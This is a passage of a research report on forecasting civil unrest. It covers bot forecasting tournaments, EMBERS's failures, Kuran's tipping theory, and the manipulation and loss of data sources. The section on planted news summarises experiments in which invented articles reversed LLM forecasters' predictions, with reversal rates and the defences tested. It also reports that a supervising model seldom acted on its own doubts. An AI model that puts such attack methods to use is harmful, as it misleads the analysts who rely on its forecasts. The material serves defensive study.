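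Metaculus avoids the outdated human benchmark by having professional forecasters answer the same questions as the bots at the same time. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covers a tournament that ran from January to April 2026. Ten professionals, chosen for their records on the platform, answered 99 of the bots' 297 questions. A team of the best bots scored −1.25 against them, where 0 means equal accuracy. The 95% confidence interval, from −4.87 to 2.37, includes 0, so the result doesn't show which team was more accurate. A year earlier, the bots had scored −20.03, which means, very roughly, that the professionals had put a fifth more probability on what happened.

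Nine of the ten professionals still outscored every bot. Among the bots that Metaculus ran itself, all with the same instructions, the highest scorers used GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The best bots from outside developers scored higher than any of these. Developers have since released stronger models, so the gap between bots and professionals has probably narrowed further.

### Protest questions in live tests

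These live results cover general questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver. There appears to be no published live test of language models on unrest alone. ForecastBench comes closest, because ACLED is one of its nine sources. In 2024, ACLED supplied 3,220 of the 6,435 questions in ForecastBench's question bank, although each round draws about equally from every source. A typical question asks whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. Karger and colleagues report a combined score for all the dataset questions but no separate score for protests.

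A base-rate model could answer some of these questions without using any news. If Niger usually has between 15 and 25 protests a month and has just had 24, a rise of 10% is unlikely. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that language models may have an advantage on dataset questions because looking up data and calculating base rates helps to answer them. ForecastBench publishes its questions, outcomes and forecasts, so researchers could score the protest questions separately and compare the results with those of a base-rate model.

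The models' general forecasting skill probably carries over to protests that the press covers well, since forecasting them involves much the same work of finding announcements, checking how often such plans go ahead and estimating the chance. It is less likely to carry over to places where a search finds few articles, though a model that reads local languages could find reports there that an English-speaking analyst would miss.

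Human forecasters have answered live questions about unrest. In the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How many protests and riots will ACLED record in Colombia*, 47 people forecast the total for the year to May 2024. Their final forecast gave a 97% probability to the correct range, and the actual count was 2,404. This final forecast was probably easy because most of the year's protests had already happened. An earlier question, *Will ACLED record at least 50 protests or riots* (2022), was about Saudi Arabia's Eastern Province. The platform has closed, but its questions remain in a public archive. The archive is not a fair test of today's models because their training data may include the outcomes.

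## Why the start of unrest is usually missed

In June 2013, a rise in bus fares from 3.00 to 3.20 reais set off the largest protests in Brazil's recent history. In March 2014, Ramakrishnan and colleagues reported that EMBERS had successfully forecast the rise and fall in the number of protests during June 2013. In 2016, Muthiah and colleagues, from the same team, listed these protests among both the system's successes and its misses, reporting that it had missed their start but forecast how they grew and spread to other cities.

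A forecast can follow the growth of unrest and still miss its start. Suppose a country has two protests a day for a week, then 10, 20, 30 and 40 on the next four days. A system that always forecasts yesterday's number would predict 2, 10, 20 and 30. Its forecasts would total 62 of the 100 protests and rise one day behind the actual counts. But it would give no warning of the first jump, from two protests to 10, when a warning would be most useful.

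Most of EMBERS's warnings in that period came from calls to protest, so it was doing more than repeating the previous day's number. Such calls are much easier to find once a movement exists and is announcing its next march. The HRL team's system, which also searched for announcements, underestimated the first wave in Brazil too.

### Two engineering faults

In Brazil in March 2015, EMBERS picked up the start of the protests against President Dilma Rousseff but missed their sudden growth, when around a million people took part. The developers had recently replaced the system's date-reading program, TIMEN, with HeidelTime, which covered more languages but not Portuguese. They translated the Spanish rules into Portuguese, but this did not work well enough.

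Muthiah and colleagues don't list the rules that failed, but Spanish and Portuguese name the days of the week quite differently. Monday is "lunes" in Spanish and "segunda-feira" in Portuguese, which Brazilians often shorten to "segunda", a word that also means "second". If the software cannot work out the date of an announced march, the planned protest model cannot issue a warning about it. The team later corrected the problem.

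The other fault affected forecasts for Mexico on December 1, 2014, when people in many cities protested over the case of the 43 missing students. They chose the date because it was the second anniversary of President Enrique Peña Nieto taking office. EMBERS forecast a nationwide event for that day but missed the individual cities and the number of protests. Under the scoring rules, a warning could match only one protest, so a correct national forecast earned very little credit.

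On Twitter, people wrote the date as "#1Dmx", short for December 1 in Mexico, and EMBERS could not read dates in this form. Muthiah and colleagues think this may have been one of the main reasons for the miss. A rule for this hashtag would be easy to write, because December is the only month that starts with D in Spanish. March and May are harder because both start with M. Spanish speakers use "8M" for International Women's Day on March 8 and "15M" for the movement that began in Spain on May 15, 2011. A current language model could probably tell from the context which month is meant.

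In both cases the information was public, and a person reading the posts would have understood it, so better software could have prevented the errors. But these faults are hard to notice at the time, because a broken date reader produces fewer warnings, which also happens in a calm month. The team found both causes only after the protests.

Muthiah and colleagues report no such fault for June 2013. They treat the missed start as an example of the limits of forecasting.

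### Known and unknown causes and dates

The EMBERS team sorted unrest by whether a forecaster can know its cause and its timing in advance.

| Kind of event | Cause | Timing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | Known | Known | A union announces a strike for a particular day |
| Recurring | Unknown | Known | Mothers of the disappeared gather every week in Argentina and Chile |
| Spontaneous | Known | Unknown | Brazil's protests of June 2013 |
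| Black swan | Unknown | Unknown | The rise of the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria |

The label "unknown cause" is odd for the mothers of the disappeared, whose cause is well known. It better fits the team's other example, the clashes that regularly follow Friday prayers in some countries, where the day is predictable but what the clashes are about can change from week to week.

Muthiah and colleagues consider planned and recurring events predictable, but think spontaneous ones need more research because a forecaster has to know about the underlying anger and recognise which event will set it off. They doubt that anyone can forecast the start of a black swan event, though they think models should be able to follow its momentum afterwards.

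This helps explain how a system can score well and still miss the start of a crisis. The team had found advance notice of 78% of the protests it checked, so a system that caught only those protests would have a recall of 78%, almost the same as EMBERS's final 79%. EMBERS did not work exactly this way, and lenient matching raised its recall. But overall recall does not measure how many spontaneous protests a system caught.

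Muthiah and colleagues also write that the largest and most significant protests are planned, since bringing out thousands of people takes a lot of organising. This is hard to reconcile with their choice of Brazil's protests, the biggest in their study, as the classic spontaneous case. One explanation is that a movement can begin spontaneously, for example in reaction to a fare rise, and become planned within days as organisers announce the time and place of each new march. A system that relies on announcements can then follow the movement but will have missed its beginning.

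The trigger for a protest is often an ordinary government decision. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace lists a trigger for every protest in its tracker. Angolans protested after the government cut fuel subsidies in June 2023 and again after it raised the price of diesel in July 2025. Albanians protested in March 2025 over a one-year ban on TikTok.

Forecasters can't use a list like this to estimate how likely a fuel price rise is to set off protests, because it leaves out the price rises that nobody protested against. If governments raised fuel prices 200 times and large protests followed ten of those rises, the risk would be 5%, but the tracker would show only the ten. Researchers would need a record of all 200 to estimate the risk. They could then forecast the chance of protest if a government raises prices, without having to guess when it will do so.

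### Hidden views and tipping points

In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), the economist Timur Kuran argues that uprisings come as a surprise because people who oppose their government often hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak, so even a hated government can seem secure.

The evidence that the start of unrest is usually missed comes from France in 1789, Russia in February 1917 and Iran in 1978–79. In September 1977, a CIA study described Iran as an island of stability, 16 months before the Shah went into exile in January 1979. The revolution's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, privately doubted that the Shah would fall. In December 1978, Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take him in when his French visa expired.

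In Kuran's model, each person has a private view *x*, from 0 (fully for the government) to 1 (fully for the opposition). People decide whom to support in public by weighing the social rewards of each side against the discomfort of lying about what they think. They publicly back the opposition if

$$F(S) + N(x) > f(1-S) + N(1-x)$$

Here *S* is the share of people they expect to back the opposition, *F* is the reward for siding with the opposition and *f* is the reward for siding with the government. Each reward grows with the number of people on its side. *N* is the satisfaction of being honest, which grows as their public position gets closer to their private view. The formula leaves out the benefit of living under a better government because one person can hardly affect who governs.

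Everyone's choice therefore depends on what they expect others to do. Kuran works through several imaginary societies, three of which look identical from outside because nobody publicly supports the opposition:

| | Expected support needed to tip the society | Support after it tips | Revolutionary potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society A | No amount is enough | None | 0 |
| Society B | Over 50% | 80% | 0.3 |
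| Society C | Over 20% | 100% | 0.8 |

Kuran's measure of revolutionary potential combines how close a society is to an upheaval with how large the upheaval would be. It equals the rise in support that a revolution would bring, minus the jump in expected support needed to start one. If people in Society C came to believe that 15% of the population backed the opposition, fewer than 15% would actually join and the movement would fade. If they believed it was 25%, more than 25% would join, which would persuade others, until everyone had changed sides. A model that used only public behaviour would receive the same data from all three societies, so it would give them the same risk.

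Better data would not remove the problem entirely, because a small difference between two crowds can lead to very different results. Suppose ten people in a square will each join a protest once enough others have. The first needs no others, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on up to nine. The first person starts, and all ten end up protesting. If the second person needs two others instead of one, the first protests alone. The average number needed rises only from 4.5 to 4.6, a change that no realistic poll would detect.

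*When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* describes a computer simulation of Kuran's theory that, with some refinements, reproduces rare but sweeping political cascades. This shows that the mechanism can work as Kuran describes, but not that it caused any particular revolution.

Hidden views explain some surprises better than others. In Iran, some of the evidence was visible, because demonstrations had already begun when the CIA made its study, which dismissed them as minor. Kuran's *The Politics of Revolutionary Surprise*, a Project Syndicate article from the time of the Arab Spring, limits the argument to places where repression stops people from speaking openly. Brazil in 2013 was a democracy where people could complain freely about bus fares, so fear can't be the main reason EMBERS missed the start. But tipping can make protests unpredictable even in free countries, since the ten people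 in the square weren't hiding anything and their protest was just as sensitive to small differences.

Kuran also describes triggers that could easily mislead a forecasting model. Shortly before the revolution, the Shah gave the press more freedom and allowed some open trials, partly to avoid seeming to give in to US President Jimmy Carter's human rights campaign. The reforms made criticism safer and showed Iranians how many others shared their views. A model that counted reform as a sign of stability would have lowered its forecast of unrest while the risk was rising.

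After a revolution, people's accounts make it seem easier to foresee than it was. Participants exaggerate how early they turned against the old government, and historians notice the strikes and grievances that fit the outcome. In psychology experiments, people who know how something ended overestimate how well they would have predicted it. Warning them reduces the error but doesn't remove it. This is a good reason to distrust forecasting studies that pick a famous uprising and look back for signs, as Leetaru did with news tone before the Arab Spring.

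In 1989 Kuran hoped that researchers would soon be able to measure revolutionary potential. The Allensbach Institute, a German polling organisation, was developing ways to detect the gap between people's private and public views. But Kuran warned that publishing a high figure could change the outcome, by encouraging people to revolt or by prompting the government to act first.

### Ranking countries by risk

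Forecasters may be able to identify the countries most at risk of an uprising even if nobody can forecast the day it will start. Goldstone and colleagues did this fairly well for civil wars and other instability, but their model rated the autocracies where the Arab uprisings took place as fairly safe.

In *Can Structural Conditions Explain the Onset of Nonviolent Uprisings?*, Chenoweth and Ulfelder (2015) compared models of unarmed mass uprisings based on grievances, economic modernisation, the resources available to protesters and political opportunities. The political opportunity model worked best, but all the models gave mixed results when forecasting 2011 and 2012. Chenoweth and Ulfelder suggest paying more attention to what people choose to do and less to the conditions they live in.

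In *When the Levee Breaks*, Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari (2022) asked whether such events are inherently unpredictable, as Kuran and others had argued. They divided the causes into slow-changing conditions (such as population and income), patterns of political events over the preceding months, and triggers. They considered triggers almost impossible to observe consistently across countries, so they used only conditions and events, including yearly counts from ICEWS.

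They trained eight kinds of model, and several combinations of them, on data from 1995 to 2008 and tested them on later years. They counted only campaigns that had at least 1,000 participants, lasted at least a week and sought fundamental political change. The best AUC was 0.978 for armed conflict and 0.829 for unarmed uprisings, compared with about 0.75 for Chenoweth and Ulfelder's best model. The gap between the first two fits Kuran's idea, since armed rebels can't easily hide. But like the ICEWS models, these forecast whether a conflict would be present, not whether one would begin, and presence is easier to forecast when wars are long.

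Their forecasts for 2011 show what a high AUC can hide. These are the probabilities for some of the countries in the Middle East and North Africa, from the model that did best on unarmed uprisings:

| Country | Forecast chance of an unarmed uprising | Unarmed uprising in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Morocco | 97.5% | Yes |
| Egypt | 50.7% | Yes |
| Algeria | 7.5% | No |
| Tunisia | 0.3% | Yes |
| Bahrain | 0.2% | Yes |
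| Jordan | 0.1% | Yes |
| Syria | 0% | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia | 0% | No |

Egypt's forecast was notable because unarmed uprisings occurred in only about 6% of the country-years in the data. The forecast for Tunisia, where the wave began, was one-twentieth of that average. Morocco's forecast of 97.5% was so high that the model had probably detected unrest already under way. Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari acknowledge that event counts sometimes reflect an existing conflict.

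Yet for the 17 countries in the region with a forecast, the full table implies an AUC of about 0.85. Tunisia's forecast of 0.3% was very low, but nearly all the countries that stayed calm had even lower forecasts. The ranking would have helped an analyst already watching the region. An analyst watching the whole world would probably have ignored Tunisia, because many countries elsewhere must have had forecasts above 0.3%. The reply to Kuran is therefore partly right. Models can rank countries better than chance, but the ranking may give little warning of the first uprising in a wave.

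### The youth-led protests of 2025

In 2025, protests led by Generation Z, mostly people in their teens and twenties, spread across several countries. In Indonesia, people protested in August against lawmakers' plan to raise their own allowances. The protests turned into riots after a police car ran over a motorcycle taxi driver, Affan Kurniawan, according to GIGA, a German research institute.

Nepal's government banned several major social media platforms, and protests from September 8 to 13 forced out the prime minister. Madagascar's protests began on September 25 over power cuts and poor public services, and the army took power about three weeks later.

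Young Nepalis had been sharing memes about government corruption since April, but few politicians in Kathmandu paid attention, according to Global Voices' *The flashpoint generation* (2025). SWP's *Gen Z, Digital Activism, and Regime Change in Madagascar* reports that a Facebook page called "Gen Z Madagascar" had more than 100,000 followers before the first protest there. Software that counted posts or followers could have detected the discontent in both countries.

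Neither signal showed how many people would face the police. Following a page or sharing a meme carries almost no risk, whereas people who march can lose their jobs or their lives. Muthiah and colleagues similarly argue that opinion polls measure people's views but not how much they would risk for them. The 2025 protests therefore fit the part of Kuran's theory about tipping better than the part about hidden views.

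The protests also inspired one another. Madagascar's organisers drew on the examples of Nepal and Indonesia, so each uprising gave forecasters a reason to raise their risk estimates for other countries. By October 2025, analysts expected the protests to reach new regions, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. On October 29, RANE's *Worldwide Gen Z Protesters May Be Disappointed With Their Success* (2025) argued that forecasters could identify the countries where mass protests were likely. RANE, a risk analysis firm, looked for long-standing grievances, a trigger, and people willing and able to take to the streets.

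Both assessments came after the uprisings in Nepal and Madagascar, so they forecast that a wave would continue. A limited web search found no forecast of either uprising made before it began. The search did not cover risk indices, conflict forecasts or prediction markets, so an earlier warning may exist.

*Understanding the Structural Roots of Nepal's Gen Z Movement*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, argues that early warning should consider a country's deeper vulnerabilities as well as immediate signs of conflict. This is sensible, but many countries with the same vulnerabilities stay calm. ASIS International cites a World Bank estimate that one in seven young people is unemployed in both China and Indonesia, but only Indonesia had mass youth protests in 2025.

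Forecasting significant protests in a country is also much easier than forecasting that they will bring down its government. Carnegie's tracker lists significant antigovernment protests in more than 57 countries, nearly 30% of the world's total, in the year to September 2026. A forecast that Nepal would have such a protest within a year would have been reasonable without any model. If protests forced out five governments a year, the average country's risk would be under 3%. A model that put Nepal's risk at five times that average would still have given its government less than a 15% chance of falling, and would not have predicted the week.

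## Manipulated, censored and closed data sources

Forecasts can also fail because the public data are misleading or missing. People can fake posts and news reports, governments can delete posts or cut off the internet, and platforms can stop sharing their data. All of this is well documented, but there is much less evidence that it has changed an unrest forecast. There seems to be no published case of anyone deceiving a working unrest forecasting system, and Muthiah and colleagues attribute none of EMBERS's misses to manipulation. This is only weak reassurance, because the team does not report what caused its false alarms, which could include warnings based on fake calls to protest that nobody answered.

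### Fake accounts and staged rallies

The Internet Research Agency, a Kremlin-linked "troll farm" in St. Petersburg, made the best-documented attempts to manufacture protests. In May 2016 it used two Facebook groups, Heart of Texas and United Muslims of America, to call simultaneous opposing rallies outside an Islamic centre in Houston. Nearly 15,000 people saw ads for the events, according to PolitiFact. About 10 people came to the Heart of Texas rally and 60 to the counter-protest, Houston Press reported. The agency organised dozens of US rallies. Some drew hundreds of people and others few or none, according to the Mueller report on Russian interference, as quoted by the Texas radio station KUT (2019).

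EMBERS did not cover the United States, but its planned protest model searched Facebook for this kind of event page. A forecast based on the Houston pages would have been correct, since both protests took place, but it would have misled an analyst about who was behind them and how much local anger there was. The agency's rallies that drew nobody would have produced false alarms.

Google Cloud, whose security firm Mandiant investigated the pro-China campaign HaiEnergy, reported that the campaign may have financed at least two protests in Washington and then used them as material for its own articles. One drew only about a dozen people, and the hired protesters, who included musicians and actors, apparently did not know who was behind it, according to KRDO. Event-coding software would have recorded the protests, but not that someone had paid for them. *Pro-PRC Influence Campaign Expands to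 Dozens of Social Media Platforms* (Serabian and Foster, 2021) describes another network of fake accounts that tried to bring protesters onto US streets.

Fake accounts can also make a topic look popular without organising anything. In *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks*, Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues (2019) found that groups of accounts pushed keywords onto Twitter's trending list and then quickly deleted their posts. These fake trends made up at least 47% of Turkey's top five daily trends and at least 20% of the top ten global trends. More than 108,000 accounts took part, including some taken over from real users. One trend advertised a café, and another was a slogan for a candidate in Istanbul's 2019 election rerun. Popular users then adopted the slogan, so fake trends can also attract genuine attention.

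The deletions also make forecasts harder to test. A system reading Twitter live could have counted these posts before they disappeared, but a researcher who downloaded the same days' tweets a year later would not have found them, so a retrospective test could miss the manipulation.

Bots are active in real protest movements too. Li, Vasarhelyi and Vedres (2026), in *Social bots weaken activist cohesion*, studied the accounts at the core of the Black Lives Matter retweet network on June 7 and 8, 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's death. They classed 55% of the 92,078 accounts as probably automated, and about 88% of interactions involved at least one such account. Bot detection is imprecise, but even the strictest cut-off they tried gave 42%. Counting every account as a person would have exaggerated online participation, but the street protests were huge, and dismissing the online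 conversation as fake would have missed a real movement.

Bots disrupted discussion under #YaMeCanse ("I've had enough"), a hashtag from Mexico's protests over the 43 missing students, according to a 2016 study cited in *Effects of Social Bots in the Iran-Debate on Twitter* (2018). EMBERS was forecasting those protests at the time, but its team did not discuss bots when explaining the surge it had missed.

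Claims about bots can also mislead a forecaster. Two days before a march planned for November 15, 2025, the Mexican government's fact-checking unit, Infodemia MX, said a network of coordinated accounts was artificially promoting it (*Behind the “Gen Z” March*, 2025). President Claudia Sheinbaum called the protests "inorganic", according to Ford's DW report *Mexico* (2025). About 17,000 people took part, according to International IDEA's *Mexico* (2025). Small Wars Journal's *Understanding Resistance and Mobilization in Mexico* (2025) disputes both the government's account and press reports of a youth movement. A forecaster who had discarded the calls to march as fake would have missed the event, whoever organised it.

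### Why counts, thresholds and tone are easy to move

Many models add up posts as evidence, so extra posts raise the forecast. Suppose a next-day model of the same form as EMBERS's volume-based one has a single input, the number of posts containing the word "strike". On a normal day there are 500 such posts, and the model gives a 20% chance of a protest. If each extra post adds 0.001 to the log-odds, then 2,000 fake posts change the forecast as follows:

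$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \log\frac{0.2}{0.8} + 0.001 \times 2000$$

This gives a probability of 65%, more than triple the original, even though no additional people intend to march. EMBERS's real model depended less on any single input, but nearly all its inputs were word counts, so a campaign that used many protest words could raise many of them at once.

EMBERS's 20-retweet threshold worked well at screening out unpopular or careless posts, but that doesn't show how well it would work against people trying to get past it.

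Bots can also shift the average tone of posts. If 1,000 posts have an average score of 0 and bots add 250 posts that score −5, the average drops to −1. *Bots increase exposure to negative and inflammatory content in online social systems* (2018) reports that bots sent violent content to influential supporters of independence around Catalonia's 2017 referendum. *Social bots sour activist sentiment without eroding engagement* (2024) reports that bots made activists' sentiment more negative but did not weaken their engagement. Tone can therefore worsen while activity stays the same, which is a problem for models that use negative tone to predict unrest.

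These studies measured effects on posts and users. None of them tested what the altered data would do to a forecast.

### Planted and synthetic news

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that uses AI tools and machine translation to publish huge numbers of articles. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, reports that the network had targeted more than 80 countries and regions. PULSE-Z, citing a count by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, reports that it published up to 23,000 articles a day, compared with about 6,000 in 2024.

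These articles also reach the archives that AI developers use. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages on which many language models are trained, contained 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Their presence in the archive does not prove that any model learned from them. Llama 3.1 could reproduce, almost word for word, an article by the Russian state outlet RT that Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. But DFRLab could not get it to reproduce text from another Russian campaign with nearly 10,000 archived pages.

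Event databases are vulnerable to false reports because coding software cannot check whether a reported protest took place. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) says that crawlers such as GDELT's collect from tens of thousands of sites without vetting them. *Predicting Country Instability Using Bayesian Deep Learning and Random Forest* (2024) notes that it is unclear how many outlets GDELT monitors. Nobody seems to have published a count of invented protests in GDELT or ICEWS, and they would be hard to find among the many ordinary coding errors. If a forecaster used GDELT both as an input and as ground truth, a planted report of a protest could raise the forecast and then make it look correct.

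Direct evidence that invented news changes language models' forecasts comes only from experiments. Lu and Zhang tested three forecasters built on small open models, using 500 settled questions and an archive of 17.4 million news articles to which they added invented ones. One invented article per question moved 56% of the forecasts that had been on the other side of 50% to the side the article supported. Five per question moved about 70% and worsened the best forecaster's Brier score from 0.18 to 0.37.

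Some of this effect comes from adding any relevant text, since five neutral articles on the same topic also moved between 17% and 32% of forecasts across the 50% line. The forecasters were also weak without the invented articles. Only 15% of the questions resolved as yes, so answering 15% every time would have scored 0.127, better than any of them did.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, ran a similar test with five stronger models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. They also rebuilt two leading forecasting systems, the AIA Forecaster and xAI's Grok system, from published descriptions and had them search a fixed archive instead of the web. The table gives the results for political questions with one invented article. A reversal is a forecast that crossed 50% to the article's side.

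| System | Runs in which its search found the article | Forecasts reversed, using its own search | Forecasts reversed, with the article supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search, one forecast | 33% | 31% | 88% |
| AIA Forecaster | 98% | 63% | 63% |
| Grok system | 97% | 74% | 77% |

The two advanced systems run many searches, which helps them forecast well but also makes them very likely to find an invented article. Across all the prediction-market questions, a genuine article in the same position moved only 17% of forecasts across the 50% line. The political questions were not specifically about protest, and the rebuilt systems lack some features of the commercial ones, so these percentages are only a rough guide to the effect on unrest forecasts.

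The models could not reliably tell invented news from real news. When Zhang and Stadie asked whether single passages were fabricated, the models flagged 98% of the invented ones but also 46% of the genuine ones. A model can't use its training to check an event that happened after the training data ended. In the AIA system, a supervising model noted in 29% of runs that the story rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage, but it replaced the forecast in only 10 of 300 runs. A person reading its reasoning could have seen the doubt, but the final probability would usually not have reflected it.

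Conflicting reports did not make the forecasts more cautious either. In a test on stock prices, models received two invented articles that pointed in opposite directions. The conflict appeared in 83% of their written explanations, but none of the 614 explanations hedged on the direction. The same failure to hedge would be dangerous in the first hours of a protest, when reports of crowds and casualties often conflict.

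Average accuracy can hide the damage done by invented articles. On the stock questions, the articles happened to point the right way about half the time, so overall accuracy barely changed (48% before the attack, 52% after). Where the article was wrong, accuracy fell from 50% to 15%. With unrest, by contrast, calm is much more common than crisis, so invented reports of a coming uprising would produce many false alarms and soon lower the forecaster's score. Invented reports of calm would usually turn out to be right and would mislead the forecaster only in the rare month when unrest began.

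### Deleted posts, shutdowns and private channels

Censorship can remove calls to gather, the posts that announcement-based forecasts need most. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors mainly deleted posts that could lead people to gather or protest, and left much criticism of the government online. The Weibo posts that Qin, Strömberg and Wu studied still helped predict protests. Their result doesn't show how much better the predictions would have been without censorship, or whether such posts are still useful today.

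An internet shutdown removes far more data. Egypt's government cut off almost all of the country's internet access shortly before the mass protests of January 28, 2011. In the earlier example, a drop from 500 posts to none would lower the forecast from 20% to 13%, just when it should rise. A better system would treat the lack of posts as missing data, but it would need another source, such as internet traffic measurements, to tell a shutdown from a fault in its own data collection.

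Blocking platforms can also provoke unrest. Nepal's social media ban in 2025 helped set off protests, and it would have removed much of the data from any model that relied on the banned platforms. A forecaster could still have treated news of the ban as a warning sign. Efforts to avoid censorship can be informative too. Tor use rose before protests in Venezuela, for example, although a full internet shutdown would also cut off Tor.

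The closest measurement of how such losses affect a forecast comes from testing EMBERS without social media, which reduced recall by a third. A shutdown would probably do more harm, because it would also disrupt local news sites and blogs, which the test kept.

Organisers can also move to private chat groups that public data collection misses. There is no good measurement of how much this has reduced forecasters' recall. Large marches will probably remain visible in advance, because their organisers still have to tell strangers where to go. EMBERS found more announced protests through news and blogs than through Twitter. Small protests in repressive countries, where organisers have the most reason to hide, are more likely to disappear from the data.

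### Platforms that change or close

The meaning of data can change even when nobody is trying to deceive forecasters. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from web searches, is a well-known example. In 2014 David Lazer and colleagues reported in *Science* that it had overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011. They argued that Google's changes to its search engine were a likely cause.

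A protest forecast could fail in the same way. If a platform starts showing political posts to fewer people, a call to march that would once have received 25 retweets might get only 15. Under EMBERS's rule, the call would no longer trigger a warning, although just as many people might be planning to march. A fixed threshold therefore needs regular checks against recent protests.

In February 2023, Twitter announced that it would end free access to its data interface. Until then, approved academics could collect up to 10 million tweets a month for free. Later that year, a plan costing $5,000 a month allowed one million tweets. At that rate, the 354 million tweets behind Cadena and colleagues' study of protest cascades would have cost about $1.8 million, although very large contracts were cheaper per tweet.

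This was a serious loss for protest forecasting, since most of EMBERS's models used Twitter. No published study seems to have measured how much accuracy live unrest forecasts lost as a result. The change also made manipulation harder for outsiders to study. Elmas and colleagues found the fake trends using an archive that recorded when users deleted tweets, and Li and colleagues based their 2026 paper on tweets from 2020.

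News data have also become patchier. *Measuring Organizational Influence on Digital News* (Carragher and Carley, 2026) reports that many US news sites blocked GDELT's crawlers after changes of ownership, so the affected months had to be left out. GDELT also appears to have stopped maintaining its record of news front pages in October 2025. Klimin reports that the gap in GDELT's data in June 2025 reduced the number of incidents recorded in a University of Maryland database of cyberattacks. The articles Klimin recovered from web archives had a different mix of tone and themes from GDELT's records, so filling a gap this way can create an artificial change in the data.

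### Defences and their costs

The result of removing bots to guard against manipulation depends heavily on the cut-off for classifying accounts as bots. In the Black Lives Matter network, removal would leave 45% of the accounts at one cut-off and 58% at another, so the number of supposed humans would differ by nearly 30% with no change in the protest. Automation is not always deceptive. An account openly named @endsarsbot_ retweeted 429 posts in support of Nigeria's #EndSARS protests against police abuse, according to *#EndSARS Protest* (2023).

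Removing repeated posts is simpler. Mishler, Wonus and colleagues (2017), in *Filtering Tweets for Social Unrest*, reduced 33.9 million Arabic tweets to 16.2 million by deleting duplicates, retweets and unusable text. This limits how much copied posts can inflate a count, but it also discards the retweets that show how a call to protest is spreading. The researchers then trained software to identify posts about unrest, with a precision of 0.88. The software classified posts only by relevance, so a convincing fake call to protest would pass.

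Forecasters who use news data can require several sources for each event. Ye and colleagues kept only GDELT events that at least 50 different news sources had mentioned in a day. This filter excludes many personal blogs and coding errors, but it would also exclude most small protests, which only local papers cover. Events reported by a large network of synthetic sites might still pass.

Researchers have tested some defences for language models against planted articles. The last two columns of the table below give the share of forecasts that moved to the side the planted articles supported. The first four rows come from Zhang and Stadie's questions about stocks, and the last two rows come from Lu and Zhang's general questions.

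| Defence | Planted material | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model removes passages it judges to be invented | One invented article | 74% | 23% |
| Same | A real article with one fact changed | 32% | 32% |
| Eight forecasts from separate parts of the archive, taking the median | One invented article | 82% | 14% |
| Same | Four versions of one invented story | 33% | 38% |
| Use only the 2,000 most common publishers | Five articles from obscure publishers | 74% | 14% |
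| Same | Five articles with a false publisher name | 74% | 77% |

The fall from 82% to 14% exaggerates the benefit of splitting the archive, because the 82% assumes that the invented article was in the input to all eight forecasts. In another test, where the systems did their own searches, splitting the archive reduced reversals only from 22% to 14%.

Combining the first two defences kept reversals at 7 to 11% against four planted articles, about the level expected from random variation. With sixteen, the rate rose to 18%. The combination also discarded 39% of the genuine news and changed 29% of forecasts when there was no attack. This is a serious problem for unrest forecasters, because the first report of a protest may come from a single source and look just like a fabricated one. A system that searches the open web can't split up an archive, because it doesn't control one.

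A list of trusted publishers works only if the system can verify who published an article. Checking web addresses instead of publishers' names would help, but HaiEnergy placed articles on subdomains of real US news outlets, so a genuine address is not always enough to confirm the publisher.

The strongest check against manipulation is evidence that is hard to fake. *Predicting Country Instability Using Bayesian Deep Learning and Random Forest* recommends testing GDELT's records against separate data, possibly including maps and satellite images. Crowd size is also useful, since hiring 17,000 people costs far more than hiring a dozen. But most physical evidence appears only once people are on the streets. It can correct the record of what happened and improve forecasts of whether a protest will continue, but it can rarely confirm a call to protest beforehand.

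## Using automated forecasts for strategic warning

Strategic warning means telling decision-makers about a coming crisis while they can still act on it. Even a forecast built on sound data can be useless to them if it comes too late, adds nothing to what they know, or fails to convince them.

How early a warning must come depends on the response. A police commander can call in extra officers within a day or two. An embassy may need weeks to send its staff's families home, and a government may need months to redesign a fuel subsidy. Existing systems offer either a few days' notice of marches already announced or a general risk level for a whole country over months or years. A foreign ministry would probably most like to know a few weeks ahead which city will see unrest, but there is little evidence that any system can provide this unless the organisers have published the date.

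Scores such as precision do not measure whether a warning told readers anything new. A correct warning of a strike that newspapers have already announced still counts as a full success. A better test would be to ask analysts for a probability before and after they see the forecast. If an analyst moves from 60% to 90% and the protest takes place, the analyst's Brier score improves from 0.16 to 0.01. If the analyst was already at 90%, the forecast added nothing, however accurate it was. The EMBERS team's four-year review reports no such test.

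### How analysts used EMBERS

Analysts in several branches of government worked with the EMBERS team, and Muthiah and colleagues describe two ways they used the system. Some wanted as many warnings as possible and then filtered them by hand, while others wanted a few reliable warnings about one region. The team's example of the second group is an analyst testing whether disruptions in the oil market led to unrest in Venezuela. This is research that uses EMBERS as a dataset, so it does not require the forecasts to reach anyone in time.

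To serve both groups, the developers let analysts set their own minimum for the predicted quality score that EMBERS used to filter warnings. The official results give a rough idea of the trade-off between catching more protests and sending more false warnings. For every 100 protests, EMBERS caught 15 more at month 12 than at month 24 but sent about 52 more false warnings, or between three and four for each extra protest caught. The system also changed between those dates, so the minimum score explains only part of the difference.

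EMBERS initially averaged about 27 warnings a day, few enough for an analyst to filter by hand. At five minutes each, filtering them would take a little over two hours.

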